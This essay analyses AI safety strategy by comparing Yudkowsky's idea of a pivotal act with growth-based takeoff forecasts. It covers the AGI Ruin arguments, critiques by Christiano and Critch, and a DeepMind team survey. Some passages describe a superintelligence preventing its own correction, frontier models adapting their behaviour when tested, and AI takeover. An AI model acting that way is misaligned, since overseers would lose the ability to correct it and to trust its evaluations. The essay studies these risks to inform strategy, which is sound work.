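# Pivotal acts and economic growth as guides to AI safety strategy

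## Two yardsticks and the questions they answer

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that greatly and lastingly raises the chance of a good long-run outcome, typically by stopping others from building unsafe AI. Some researchers think anyone with a plan for making advanced AI safe should be able to name the pivotal act it leads to. Others ask how fast world output will grow as AI improves, and use the answer to judge how suddenly advanced AI will arrive and how much warning people will get.

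Pivotal acts and economic growth help answer different questions, though participants in the debate often treat them as rival ways of thinking about strategy. The idea of a pivotal act is used to test whether a plan would end the danger if it worked. Economic growth is a sign of the conditions in which the plan has to work, including how fast change will come and whether people will be able to see it coming. Using either yardstick means assuming a particular picture of the danger.

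### The danger

The alignment problem is usually described as the challenge of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes it this way too, but points out that this leaves open whose values count. A system could follow its developer's wishes perfectly and still be bad for everyone else.

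The problem is hard partly because of how developers make these systems. Rather than writing a modern AI's behaviour line by line, they train a neural network, a large web of adjustable connections, on examples. An algorithm changes the strength of the connections until the outputs score well. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but the behaviour that scores well may not be what they wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this case to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water exactly as ordered and floods the house. A system may also do well throughout training and then behave very differently in use. Testing may not catch this, because frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

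An AI can harm people without being hostile to them. In this literature, saying that an AI has a goal means only that its behaviour reliably steers events towards some result. Pursuing that result can harm people who are in the way or who need something it uses up.

If a weak AI system behaves badly, someone can notice and switch it off or retrain it. This may fail with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it could anticipate the correction and prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such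 as working autonomously.

The people in this debate worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several more precise definitions, including one based on how much an event lowers the expected value of the future and another based on the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves tentatively suggests that these two are equivalent once "potential" is properly understood. Under either definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe, for example if a misaligned AI permanently controlled the world's resources.

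It also follows that a very bad event may not be an existential catastrophe. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of robotic cars that all malfunction at once and run down pedestrians. These deaths would not amount to an existential catastrophe because humanity could still recover.

The acute risk period is the time when some actor could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe. One careful developer building a safe system does not end the period, since a less careful developer can still build an unsafe one. Arbital's entry compares this to a deck of cards in which each card is an AI and the few aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Someone keeps dealing until they draw an ace or a card that stops the deal. Drawing a harmless card, such as a chess program or a voice assistant, leaves the aces in the deck.

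The acute risk period could end without catastrophe in several ways. People might learn to align a superintelligence and then use it, or many such systems, to keep dangerous ones from doing damage. Institutions might prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, put more weight on institutions in its strategy update, MIRI (2024). It considered it more possible than before that governments would forestall unaligned, smarter-than-human AI through regulation, or that humanity would take on a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period. Neither route requires an AI to take the decisive action.

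### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI with overwhelming effects. When it starts is a separate question, which people in the field call "timelines". Takeoff might begin in 2027 and last ten years, or begin in 2040 and last a week.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* collects the main ways of describing the speed of an AI takeoff. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The speed matters because a slow takeoff should give humanity time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem.

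AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. "Human-level" is hard to define when a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This ambiguity is much of the reason an economic definition is appealing, since statisticians already measure output.

The meaning of "slow" has since shifted, causing much confusion. Many writers now use it for a smooth takeoff, in which each generation of AI is only somewhat more powerful than the last. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, since useful early systems can help people build later ones sooner. A "slow" takeoff in this sense could be over within a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

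### Output, growth and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of a country's output. Tim Callen, in *Gross Domestic Product*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, defines it as the monetary value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a given period. "Final" means bought by the end user. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour that went into it is not counted separately, because the loaf's price already includes it.

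If bakers sold the same number of loaves at twice the price, GDP at current prices (nominal GDP) would double even though nobody had more bread. Statisticians divide out the change in prices to get real GDP. In this debate, "growth" always means growth in real GDP.

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Adding up countries' output requires a common currency, but market exchange rates are misleading because prices differ between countries. A haircut, for example, costs less in Bishkek than in New York. The IMF calculates world growth as an average of national growth rates, weighting each country by its share of world output after correcting for these price differences. An AI boom confined to a few countries would therefore raise world growth much less than it raised growth in those countries. A country that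 produces a fifth of world output would have to grow 15 percentage points faster to add 3 points to world growth.

The doubling time is the number of years that output takes to double at a steady rate. If *g* is the yearly growth rate, written as a fraction, the doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 3% a year, for instance, *T* is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years. This is shorter than the 33 years that simple addition would give, because each year's growth builds on the output of the year before.

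| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.16 |
| 9% | 8 | 1.54 |
| 19% | 4 | 2.39 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3.71 |
| 100% | 1 | 32 |

Recent world growth falls in the top row of the table. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, puts average growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. He reserves the term "explosive growth" for a rate ten times as high. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* puts world output in 2019 at twice that of 2000, which implies growth of roughly 3.7% a year. The earliest doublings surely took millennia. In October 2026 the IMF put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If growth stayed at 3.1%, output would double in a little under 23 years.

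The last column of the table helps show why strategists care about these rates. Suppose that governments need five years to negotiate and ratify a treaty on AI. At 3% growth, the world economy would be about a sixth larger by the time they finished. At 19% it would have more than doubled, and at 100% it would be 32 times as large, so the treaty would probably cover technology that was no longer in use.

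### A test of plans and a sign of scenarios

The term "pivotal act" comes from a 2015 Arbital entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who defined it narrowly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term caught on only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the entry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the growth definition of slow takeoff in a February 2018 blog post. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one.

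The pivotal-act test is meant to identify plans that sound somewhat helpful but would not end the acute risk period. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that many plans are like this, and that many would still fail if people carried them all out together. Suppose a laboratory wants to develop a better method for detecting deception in AI systems. The method would be useful, but to pass the test the laboratory must also explain who will adopt it, what happens to developers who refuse, and at what point nobody can build a catastrophic AI any longer. Growth statistics have no bearing on whether that explanation is coherent.

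Forecasts of economic growth bear on whether a safety plan will have time to work. A plan that relies on regulators noticing a problem, passing laws and enforcing them needs years of visible change before dangerous systems arrive. If AI transforms the economy gradually, those years may exist. If the economy looks ordinary until shortly before someone builds a superintelligence, they may not, and the plan would then fail for lack of time even if its logic is sound.

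The chance that a plan ends the danger is the sum, over all possible scenarios, of each scenario's probability multiplied by the plan's chance of success in that scenario. Thinking about pivotal acts improves the estimates of success, while evidence about growth, if it is reliable, improves the estimates of how probable each scenario is.

Two donors can agree about how likely a plan is to work at each speed of change and still back different plans, because they disagree about which speed is likely. In an invented example, a treaty has a 40% chance of ending the danger if change comes over several visible years, and a 5% chance if it comes within months. A technical plan run by one laboratory has a 15% chance in either case, and a donor can pay for only one of the two. A donor who thinks the gradual scenario is 70% likely should back the treaty, whose overall chance is then 29.5%. A donor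 who thinks it is only 20% likely should back the laboratory, because the treaty's overall chance is then 12%.

In practice few people have such numbers, so they rely on whichever yardstick they trust more. For funders, this affects where and when they spend money. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that Open Philanthropy studies growth because a working timeline for transformative AI helps it set priorities between its cause areas. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, defined it as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year. A laboratory that accepts the pivotal-act test has to decide what it would do with a very powerful system, whereas one that expects a long and visible transition can leave more of that decision to others. Governments face what the *International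 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, their measures may be useless or harmful, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave their societies exposed. A government that waits for AI to show up in the growth figures in effect takes the second risk, and whether that is wise depends on whether the figures change before the danger arrives.

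## The case for judging a plan by whether it leads to a pivotal act

Anyone who doubts that growth figures will give warning in time still has to choose between safety plans. Yudkowsky proposes asking whether a plan leads to a pivotal act. Under the definition in his Arbital entry, an event qualifies if it settles matters in humanity's favour or drastically raises the probability that they will go well. The definition uses a billion-year horizon, which rules out anything whose effects would fade within a few centuries, however welcome it might be at the time.

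Yudkowsky declared the term "guarded", which means he reserved it for a narrow meaning because he expected pressure to widen it. The companion entry *guarded definition* gives the example of Alice, who wants an evolutionary biology programme to fund her study of supermarket shoppers. She argues that shopping is natural selection because people are part of nature and they select food. If the biologists then coin "ecologically natural selection" to mean birds breeding in the wild, it would be very rude of Alice to argue that the new term covers supermarkets too.

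When someone proposes a project because it will help humanity survive AI, a critic may show that it matters less than it seemed. The project's supporters can still call it "relevant", and nobody can refute that, because almost everything has some bearing on the future.

Some readers object to guarding the term's meaning. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argued that nobody can make a usage rude by declaring it so. The commenter also suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the entry describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another commenter suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less protection. These complaints about the label are reasonable, but funders need to distinguish decisive projects from vaguely relevant ones whatever the label is.

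### The oracle, the truckers and the uploaded researchers

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Arbital dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safe, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. She plans to ask it which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger. Bob replies that even this answer could steer people towards building a hostile AI. Alice then settles for a machine that can only prove theorems chosen in advance, using Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A checker reads each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and nobody sees the proof.

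Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says the machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own research only a week or a month ahead, because most of MIRI's work is thinking up the theorems. If Alice lets the machine suggest theorems as well, it regains a way to influence how people design AI. Yudkowsky advises saying explicitly how a restricted AI would save the world, since working out the details often reveals that the plan is either unsafe or useless.

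Yudkowsky also listed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis among events that would not change humanity's long-run prospects, along with curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, after working with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. The proof got a lot of attention, as in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), but it did not stop anyone from building an unsafe AI or show anyone how to build a safe one. So Yudkowsky's classification looks right. The result is weaker evidence about Alice's oracle, because Claude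 is a general system that does far more than prove theorems on request. Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. It could well be, since an event can be a good sign of how close the danger is without reducing it.

In Yudkowsky's example about truck drivers, a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity starts offering grants for "AI safety". Applicants realise that they could write a paper on robotic vehicles putting truckers out of work, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. Either paper would be much easier to finish than research on how to make an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers. Yudkowsky agrees that unemployment and crushed workers are bad. But he rejects the applicants' next argument, that unemployment could slow world growth, slower growth would make countries more hostile to each other, and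 hostile countries would find it harder to prevent an AI arms race.

Each step is plausible, but the effect shrinks at every one. Truckers' jobs are one of many influences on world growth, and growth is one of many influences on how countries get along. In Arbital's terms, the paper is one of many inputs into a "large pool of goodness". Suppose, generously, that the paper has a 1% chance of changing policy, that the new policy would remove 1% of the hostility between countries, and that removing all of it would raise the chance of preventing an arms race by 10 percentage points. The paper then raises the chance of preventing an arms race by one in 100,000.

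The applicant might answer that one in 100,000 is a lot when eight billion lives are at stake. If an arms race meant certain extinction, the paper would save 80,000 people in expectation. But with stakes this high, nearly every project looks excellent on its own, so the funder needs to compare the paper with what else the grant could fund. A technical project with a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the same extinction would save 100 times as many people in expectation.

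In the trucker argument, economic growth is something to influence in order to improve humanity's chances, whereas people who study takeoff mostly use it as a measure. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to the first use, so growth may still be an accurate measure. His verdict also depends on trucking being a small part of the economy. An AI that displaced most workers within a few years would have more than a minor influence on growth, and a plan for dealing with that would need its own assessment. It is also uncertain whether slower growth would help or hurt humanity's chances, because it would leave less money for building AI.

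Yudkowsky thinks applicants drift towards such papers because hard problems frighten them, and he argues that something is usually putting people off when hugely important work goes undone. A researcher may make no progress at all on a hard problem, but knows they can write a paper on robotic cars. Without a strict concept of what counts, funders end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway. Yudkowsky accepts that the concept would be unnecessary if people could calculate each project's effect on the long-run future, but he doubts such numbers will be available.

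Yudkowsky's positive example is an AI that follows instructions and is restricted by its makers from modelling human minds in detail. It can still design and build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. The operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher gets about 27 years of working time per calendar day, and the group does 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, so the upload doesn't save the world by itself. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. The fifty researchers are no longer racing the rest of the world at equal speed and have almost unlimited time to check their work. They would also be the only uploads in existence, whereas a new theorem would be one of a great many.

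The uploading example shows that a pivotal act need not involve force or stop anyone else's project. Arbital also lists making some humans qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today as a potential pivotal act. It lists a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, without explaining why. That classification matters to people who put their hopes in institutions, because even a very ambitious political achievement may not clearly qualify.

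### How the meaning changed

Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well. The original entry applied it to any event that decided the world's fate or drastically changed the odds, and its list of examples began with an unaligned AI taking over the universe. An editor then narrowed the term to good events, with Yudkowsky's agreement. The old usage had made questions like "what is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous, because destroying the world seems much easier than saving it. The entry now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for both kinds.

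Everyday use of the term has changed. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who objects to developers setting out to perform pivotal acts, discusses ones of the form "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, Johannes C. Mayer (2023) complains that many people equate pivotal acts with a dystopian plan to take over the world using AGI. Others use the term too broadly. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon describes people applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

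These differences affect what an argument about pivotal acts can establish. An argument that no laboratory should forcibly shut down its rivals counts against one kind of pivotal act, but not against uploading fifty researchers. A law that would delay AGI by five years isn't necessarily pivotal, because what happens in those five years also matters. The term is still in use, and LessWrong's index page *Pivotal Acts* lists posts about it up to August 2025.

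### The test in steps

Yudkowsky considers the concept of a pivotal act central to proposals for AI with deliberately limited abilities. The designer has to find a pivotal act that such an AI can perform, and limiting the AI to that act has to make it much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Arbital points out that Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both perfectly safe, but neither can be used for a pivotal act.

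Put as a procedure, the test has four steps:

1. Name the capability. What can the AI do that people cannot already do?
2. Name the act. Who uses the capability, and to do what?
3. Show what the act stops or changes. Why can't a careless developer still build a catastrophic AI afterwards, or why has that become much less likely?
4. Compare the act with everything else that affects the outcome. Would its effect stand out, or would it disappear into a large pool?

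A laboratory might plan to have its AI systems do alignment research. It can easily name the capability, which is producing and checking ideas faster than human researchers, but the act is harder to name. If the laboratory only publishes what the systems find, a developer who doesn't care about safety can ignore it, and the plan fails at the third step. It may also fail at the fourth if rival laboratories are using equally good systems to make AI more powerful. To pass, the laboratory might argue that its research will make safe AI cheaper to build than unsafe AI, so that even careless developers adopt its methods. Others can then examine that claim, which they couldn't do with "we will do alignment research."

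The first two steps are in tension because most acts that would change the outcome seem to need the broad abilities that make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky has since claimed that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that no AI too limited to be dangerous in itself could perform a pivotal act.

### The deck of cards as a calculation

Yudkowsky's deck of cards lends itself to a simple model. Suppose that safe superintelligence (a red ace) arrives at a constant rate *r* per year and unsafe superintelligence (a black ace) at a rate *b*, and that whichever comes first decides the future. In any short interval a red ace is *r*/*b* times as likely as a black one. This holds for every interval, so the chance that the first ace is red is

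*P* = *r* / (*r* + *b*).

The harmless cards don't appear in the formula, so adding any number of chess programs and voice assistants to the deck doesn't change *P*. The rates below are invented.

| Change | *r* per year | *b* per year | Average wait for an ace | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% | 10 years | 10% |
| Both rates halved | 0.5% | 4.5% | 20 years | 10% |
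| Only *b* halved | 1% | 4.5% | 18 years | 18% |
| Only *r* doubled | 2% | 9% | 9 years | 18% |
| Red and black swapped | 9% | 1% | 10 years | 90% |

Halving both rates gives people ten more years on average. Those years are worth having, but the chance of a good outcome stays at 10%. This matches Yudkowsky's view that a card is not significant if it only makes the dealing 1% slower or faster. The bottom row corresponds to his example of a pivotal card, which raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%.

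Delay does help if the ratio *r*/*b* improves in the meantime. Suppose red aces make up 10% of the total for the first ten years and 50% after that, because alignment researchers finish an important piece of work. If aces arrive at 10% a year, there is a 63% chance that one appears before the researchers finish, and the chance of a good outcome is about 25%. If AI developers slow down so that aces arrive at 5% a year, the chance of a good outcome rises to about 34%. A complete ban for the first ten years would raise it to 50%.

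These gains depend on research continuing at full speed while AI development slows. If alignment researchers need advanced AI systems to work on, halving the pace of AI might also double the time they need, from ten years to twenty. The chance of a good outcome would then fall back to 25%, the same as with no slowdown. One commenter on Raemon's post favours delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in that time, but also expects alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like. Someone who holds both views has to hope the delay begins late enough to give researchers something useful to study.

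Another commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* makes a similar point about when a delay counts as pivotal. If a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then an act that gives humanity those six years is enough. Without such a plan, the act has to give humanity as much time as it turns out to need. The commenter prefers open-ended acts because assumptions like "we will manage this very novel thing within *n* years" often turn out to be false. When Raemon raised the missing second half with people in person, it seemed new to them.

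The deck can also include a joker that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace. If institutions reach a permanent and effective ban at a rate *j*, the chance of catastrophe becomes *b* / (*r* + *b* + *j*). With *r* at 1%, *b* at 9% and *j* at 10%, that chance is 45%, compared with 90% without the joker. Yudkowsky calls such a card significant but not necessarily good, because a world that could never build superintelligence would be safe from it but might also lose much of what humanity could have achieved.

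### Whether small gains add up

Yudkowsky doesn't count a card as pivotal if it only raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though he considers it well worth having. A critic replying to Raemon's post disputes the underlying assumption that many small changes generally don't add up. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also suggests reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions.

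The formula partly supports the critic. Going from 50% to 51% means improving the ratio *r*/*b* by about 4%, while going from 10% to 90% means improving it 81-fold. If each contribution multiplies the ratio by 1.04 and none interferes with the others, about 110 of them have the same effect as Yudkowsky's pivotal card. That is a lot, but thousands of people could work on them. Paul Christiano recommends thinking in roughly these terms in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). When the outlook is bad, he advises people to try to raise the logarithm of the odds of success, which treats equal proportional improvements as equally valuable, whatever order they come in.

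Christiano thinks the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is "misguided". In his view, aligned AI systems can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow explosively. He argues that none of these contributions has to be pivotal, and that looking for one that is leads to unrealistic stories about the future and a distorted idea of what laboratories should do. Yet he agrees with much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. He says many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties, partly because researchers gravitate to whatever is most tractable.

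Raemon replies that vague plans can fail even in combination. For example, take the invented rates and suppose that half of *b* comes from developers who will adopt any good safety method, and the other half from developers who will adopt none. If the methods work perfectly, the willing developers' unsafe systems all become safe, so *r* rises to 5.5% and *b* falls to 4.5%. The chance of a good outcome then rises from 10% to 55%. More safety methods won't raise it, because they all reach the same developers. Raising it further would require someone to persuade, outcompete or stop the rest.

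The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much the contributions overlap. Those on Christiano's list overlap less than most, since a convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to act, and governments can restrain developers who ignore safety research. The same reasoning applies to a funder's portfolio of grants. A hundred projects that all improve one careful laboratory's testing methods are worth much less than the sum of their individual estimates, whereas projects that address different sources of risk may together be decisive.

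The critic on Raemon's post compares AI safety to nuclear engineering. Engineers make a power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that failures don't spread, not by one strong intervention. Heroic acts sometimes matter, and armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room in time, but most safety doesn't come from them. The analogy is helpful for the safety of a single AI system but weaker for the acute risk period as a whole, because a plant's engineers control the entire plant, while no one yet controls every AI developer. The critic does suggest that commercial incentives might reach all developers, because aligned systems may perform better and developers would then want parts of alignment, but doesn't claim that this would be enough.

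### A tidy problem that may be harder

The same critic calls the pivotal-act idea a "wrong-way reduction", a phrase from the writer David Chapman. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy, ambiguous problem with a clear-cut one that is harder than the original. Here the messy problem is how to reduce the risk from AI, and the clear-cut one is how to end the danger with a single act. The clear-cut problem lets people brainstorm specific stories, such as tiny robots that destroy the world's AI chips, but it may be much harder to solve than whatever would in fact make the world safe. The critic challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

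Rob Bensinger of MIRI defends the idea in the same discussion. He argues that AGI is new and will have its own causes and effects, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence about it. People who rely on a general rule that single events don't decide complex situations will have no warning of an exception. Bensinger also thinks the reduction makes the problem's difficulty easier to see rather than making the problem harder, because people who describe a concrete sequence of events have to face its drawbacks. He accepts that becoming concrete too early is a mistake, but thinks the people working on AI risk had mostly made the opposite mistake.

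Bensinger's answer to the historical challenge is persuasive but limited. No species has ever faced the arrival of superintelligence, so the historical record can't establish how it must go. But the record does give some reason to doubt any particular story in which one act settles everything, since such stories have been wrong about most other things. His claim about difficulty rests on his belief that humanity will die unless somebody uses new technology to stop AGI from spreading. Readers who think ordinary policy or commercial incentives might be enough have less reason to accept the reduction.

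More specifically, the critic worries that sorting things into pivotal and not pivotal leads people to sort AI systems into "strong" ones that can perform pivotal acts and "weak" ones that can't. They then decide that tools for understanding weak systems will be useless on strong ones. Each division loses information about degree. If abilities improve gradually, a tool that works on today's systems may need only modest changes for the next generation, and a planner who thinks in two categories will miss this. The card-deck formula has the same fault, because it rests on the assumption that a single ace decides the future.

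Bensinger and the critic still partly agree. The critic expects the pivotal-act approach to fail but is glad for some people to try it, and sees value in asking of any plan "what's the implied safe end here". A planner can answer that question without believing that one recognisable event will bring about the safe end. Raemon, who admits being confused about how to think about pivotal acts, advises people who reject the idea to stop using the term rather than water it down.

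## Whether an AI can be strong enough for a pivotal act and still safe

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists is one step in a longer argument. He makes it in points 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that building AGI will kill everyone. In his numbering, the steps are:

4. The world won't simply refrain from building AGI. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the powerful developers all hold back, they postpone this deadline but don't remove it.
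5. Building only a weak, harmless AI doesn't help, because someone else will build a stronger one.
6. So somebody has to align an AI well enough for one very large task, a pivotal act that prevents others from building an AGI that destroys the world.
7. No weak AI can do this. Stopping every other developer takes a lot of power, and nothing with that much power is safe merely because it is weak.
8. Developers can't leave out the dangerous abilities. An AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and in the same way the methods that solve the problems people want solved also solve others.
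9. So the builders must run an AI that could kill everybody, and must have designed it not to.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of being safe. A sponge is passively safe, because it can't do anything dangerous whatever its makers got wrong. A nuclear core is safe only while its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. He argues that an AI capable of a pivotal act can only be safe in the second way. He doesn't think building one safely is impossible in principle, and he would accept a pivotal AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he doubts that developers will meet even that standard on their first attempt with a dangerous system, and they may not get a second attempt.

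The argument can fail in two main places, points 6 and 7. Point 6 is false if people can stop dangerous development themselves, without needing an AI to do it, and point 7 is false if a passively safe AI could give them decisive help.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that developers use to train AI. He doesn't propose doing this. The phrase stands in for any act of about that strength, which he calls a mild overestimate of what is needed. In September 2021, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align an AI to perform but was just as far outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. Using an example he doesn't endorse lets him discuss how strong the AI must be without defending the act.

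Nobody can check his estimate against the act he has in mind, but he does give a general reason for the estimate. If people could stop all other developers without AI, they could do so today. Since they can't, they would need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and such an AI is no longer passively safe.

This reasoning leaves out an AI that does only what people can do, but vastly more of it. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by the LessWrong user lc, who is not an alignment researcher, describes current models searching whole applications for security flaws overnight. As of April 2026, lc thought these models did almost nothing that lc wouldn't understand if the models explained it. If AI gave a government a thousand times as many competent inspectors, the government might be able to enforce a ban that it can't enforce now, though developers could also use AI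 to evade the ban.

### What DeepMind's alignment team thought in 2022

In August 2022, two months after Yudkowsky's list appeared, Victoria Krakovna posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. In it, eight members of the alignment team at the AI laboratory DeepMind rated his arguments on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and added unsigned comments. They spoke for themselves, not for the company.

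| Yudkowsky's point | Overall response | Positions in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4. The world won't refrain | Controversial | 3 unclear, 1 mostly disagree |
| 5. Weak AI is not enough | Controversial | 2 agree, 3 disagree |
| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | Among the most disagreement | 1 mostly agree, 2 unclear, 2 disagree |
| 7. No weak pivotal act exists | Controversial | 3 agree, 1 disagree |
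| 8. Abilities generalise | Among the most agreement | 1 agree |
| 9. A pivotal AI is dangerous to run | Controversial | 2 agree, 1 mostly disagree, 1 disagree |

Not everyone commented on every point, so the last column is not a full count of the eight. The team noticed that people often agreed with a statement but not with how much danger Yudkowsky inferred from it, and that many of them chose a rating near the middle as a result. It concluded that it should have asked for two separate scores. Some people rated Yudkowsky's full text, while others rated one-sentence summaries.

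The team agreed with Yudkowsky that somebody has to end the acute risk period. It rejected point 6 because "pivotal act" suggested a single, unilateral action by a few people. One respondent thought that an understandable strategy, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another thought people could end the period without an AGI. A third listed better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks of misalignment or helping to devise regulation. This respondent also expected most of the world to oppose building a tremendously ambitious AGI, so the tiny group would be the people trying to build one rather than the people saving everyone else. These views are close to Critch's idea of a pivotal process.

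The same objection explains why the team could be more sympathetic to point 7. All three commenters who agreed with it added conditions, for example that the act must be a single drastic move or must prevent any other AGI from ever existing. Someone can accept that no weak AI could carry out such an act and still deny that anyone needs to.

The team named several cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds. One was how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world. Another was whether global cooperation is so hard that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to bring it about. A third was whether AI will become useful for alignment and cooperation before or only after it becomes capable of advanced deception. Others were whether abilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and how much more an aligned AI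 will cost than an unaligned one.

The survey records what eight people at one laboratory believed in 2022, and that laboratory was itself trying to build AGI. Krakovna has since called it very risky to deploy one's own AGI to stop everyone else's, and she considers cooperation between Western companies worth trying. Rohin Shah heads AGI safety and alignment at the same laboratory, now Google DeepMind, but he may not have been a respondent, since the survey doesn't name them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he said that Yudkowsky's arguments make misaligned goals plausible, which is why he works on the problem, but that he doesn't see how Yudkowsky gets from "plausible" to "extremely likely".

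### Whether people can refrain, with or without help

On point 4, lc thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and cites Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares as evidence. Training a leading model has become far more demanding since 2022, and hundreds of thousands of people have to cooperate to produce and deploy one. lc thinks existing governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious about it, even if algorithms improved.

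A commenter replied that this misreads the point, since Yudkowsky already grants that powerful developers can delay AGI. He denies that they can delay it permanently while hardware and software keep improving, because eventually someone in a small country will have enough of both. The two claims are compatible. Governments might be able to delay AGI for ten years but not fifty, and ten years could be enough if people use them to finish something else. Governments also have options short of a complete halt. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes both a general slowdown and moving money and people from riskier projects to safer ones among the ways to slow dangerous AI.

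Several DeepMind respondents hoped that narrow AI (AI limited to particular kinds of task) could help people cooperate, for instance by demonstrating the danger to legislators or improving public understanding. Yudkowsky had already dismissed this idea. He said that GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

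He is right that an argument on Twitter doesn't restrain anybody, but a government can, and its willingness depends partly on what its officials believe. Points 4, 5 and 7 therefore can't be judged separately. One DeepMind respondent accepted point 5 only on the assumption that point 4 is true, and point 4 is weaker if narrow AI makes cooperation easier.

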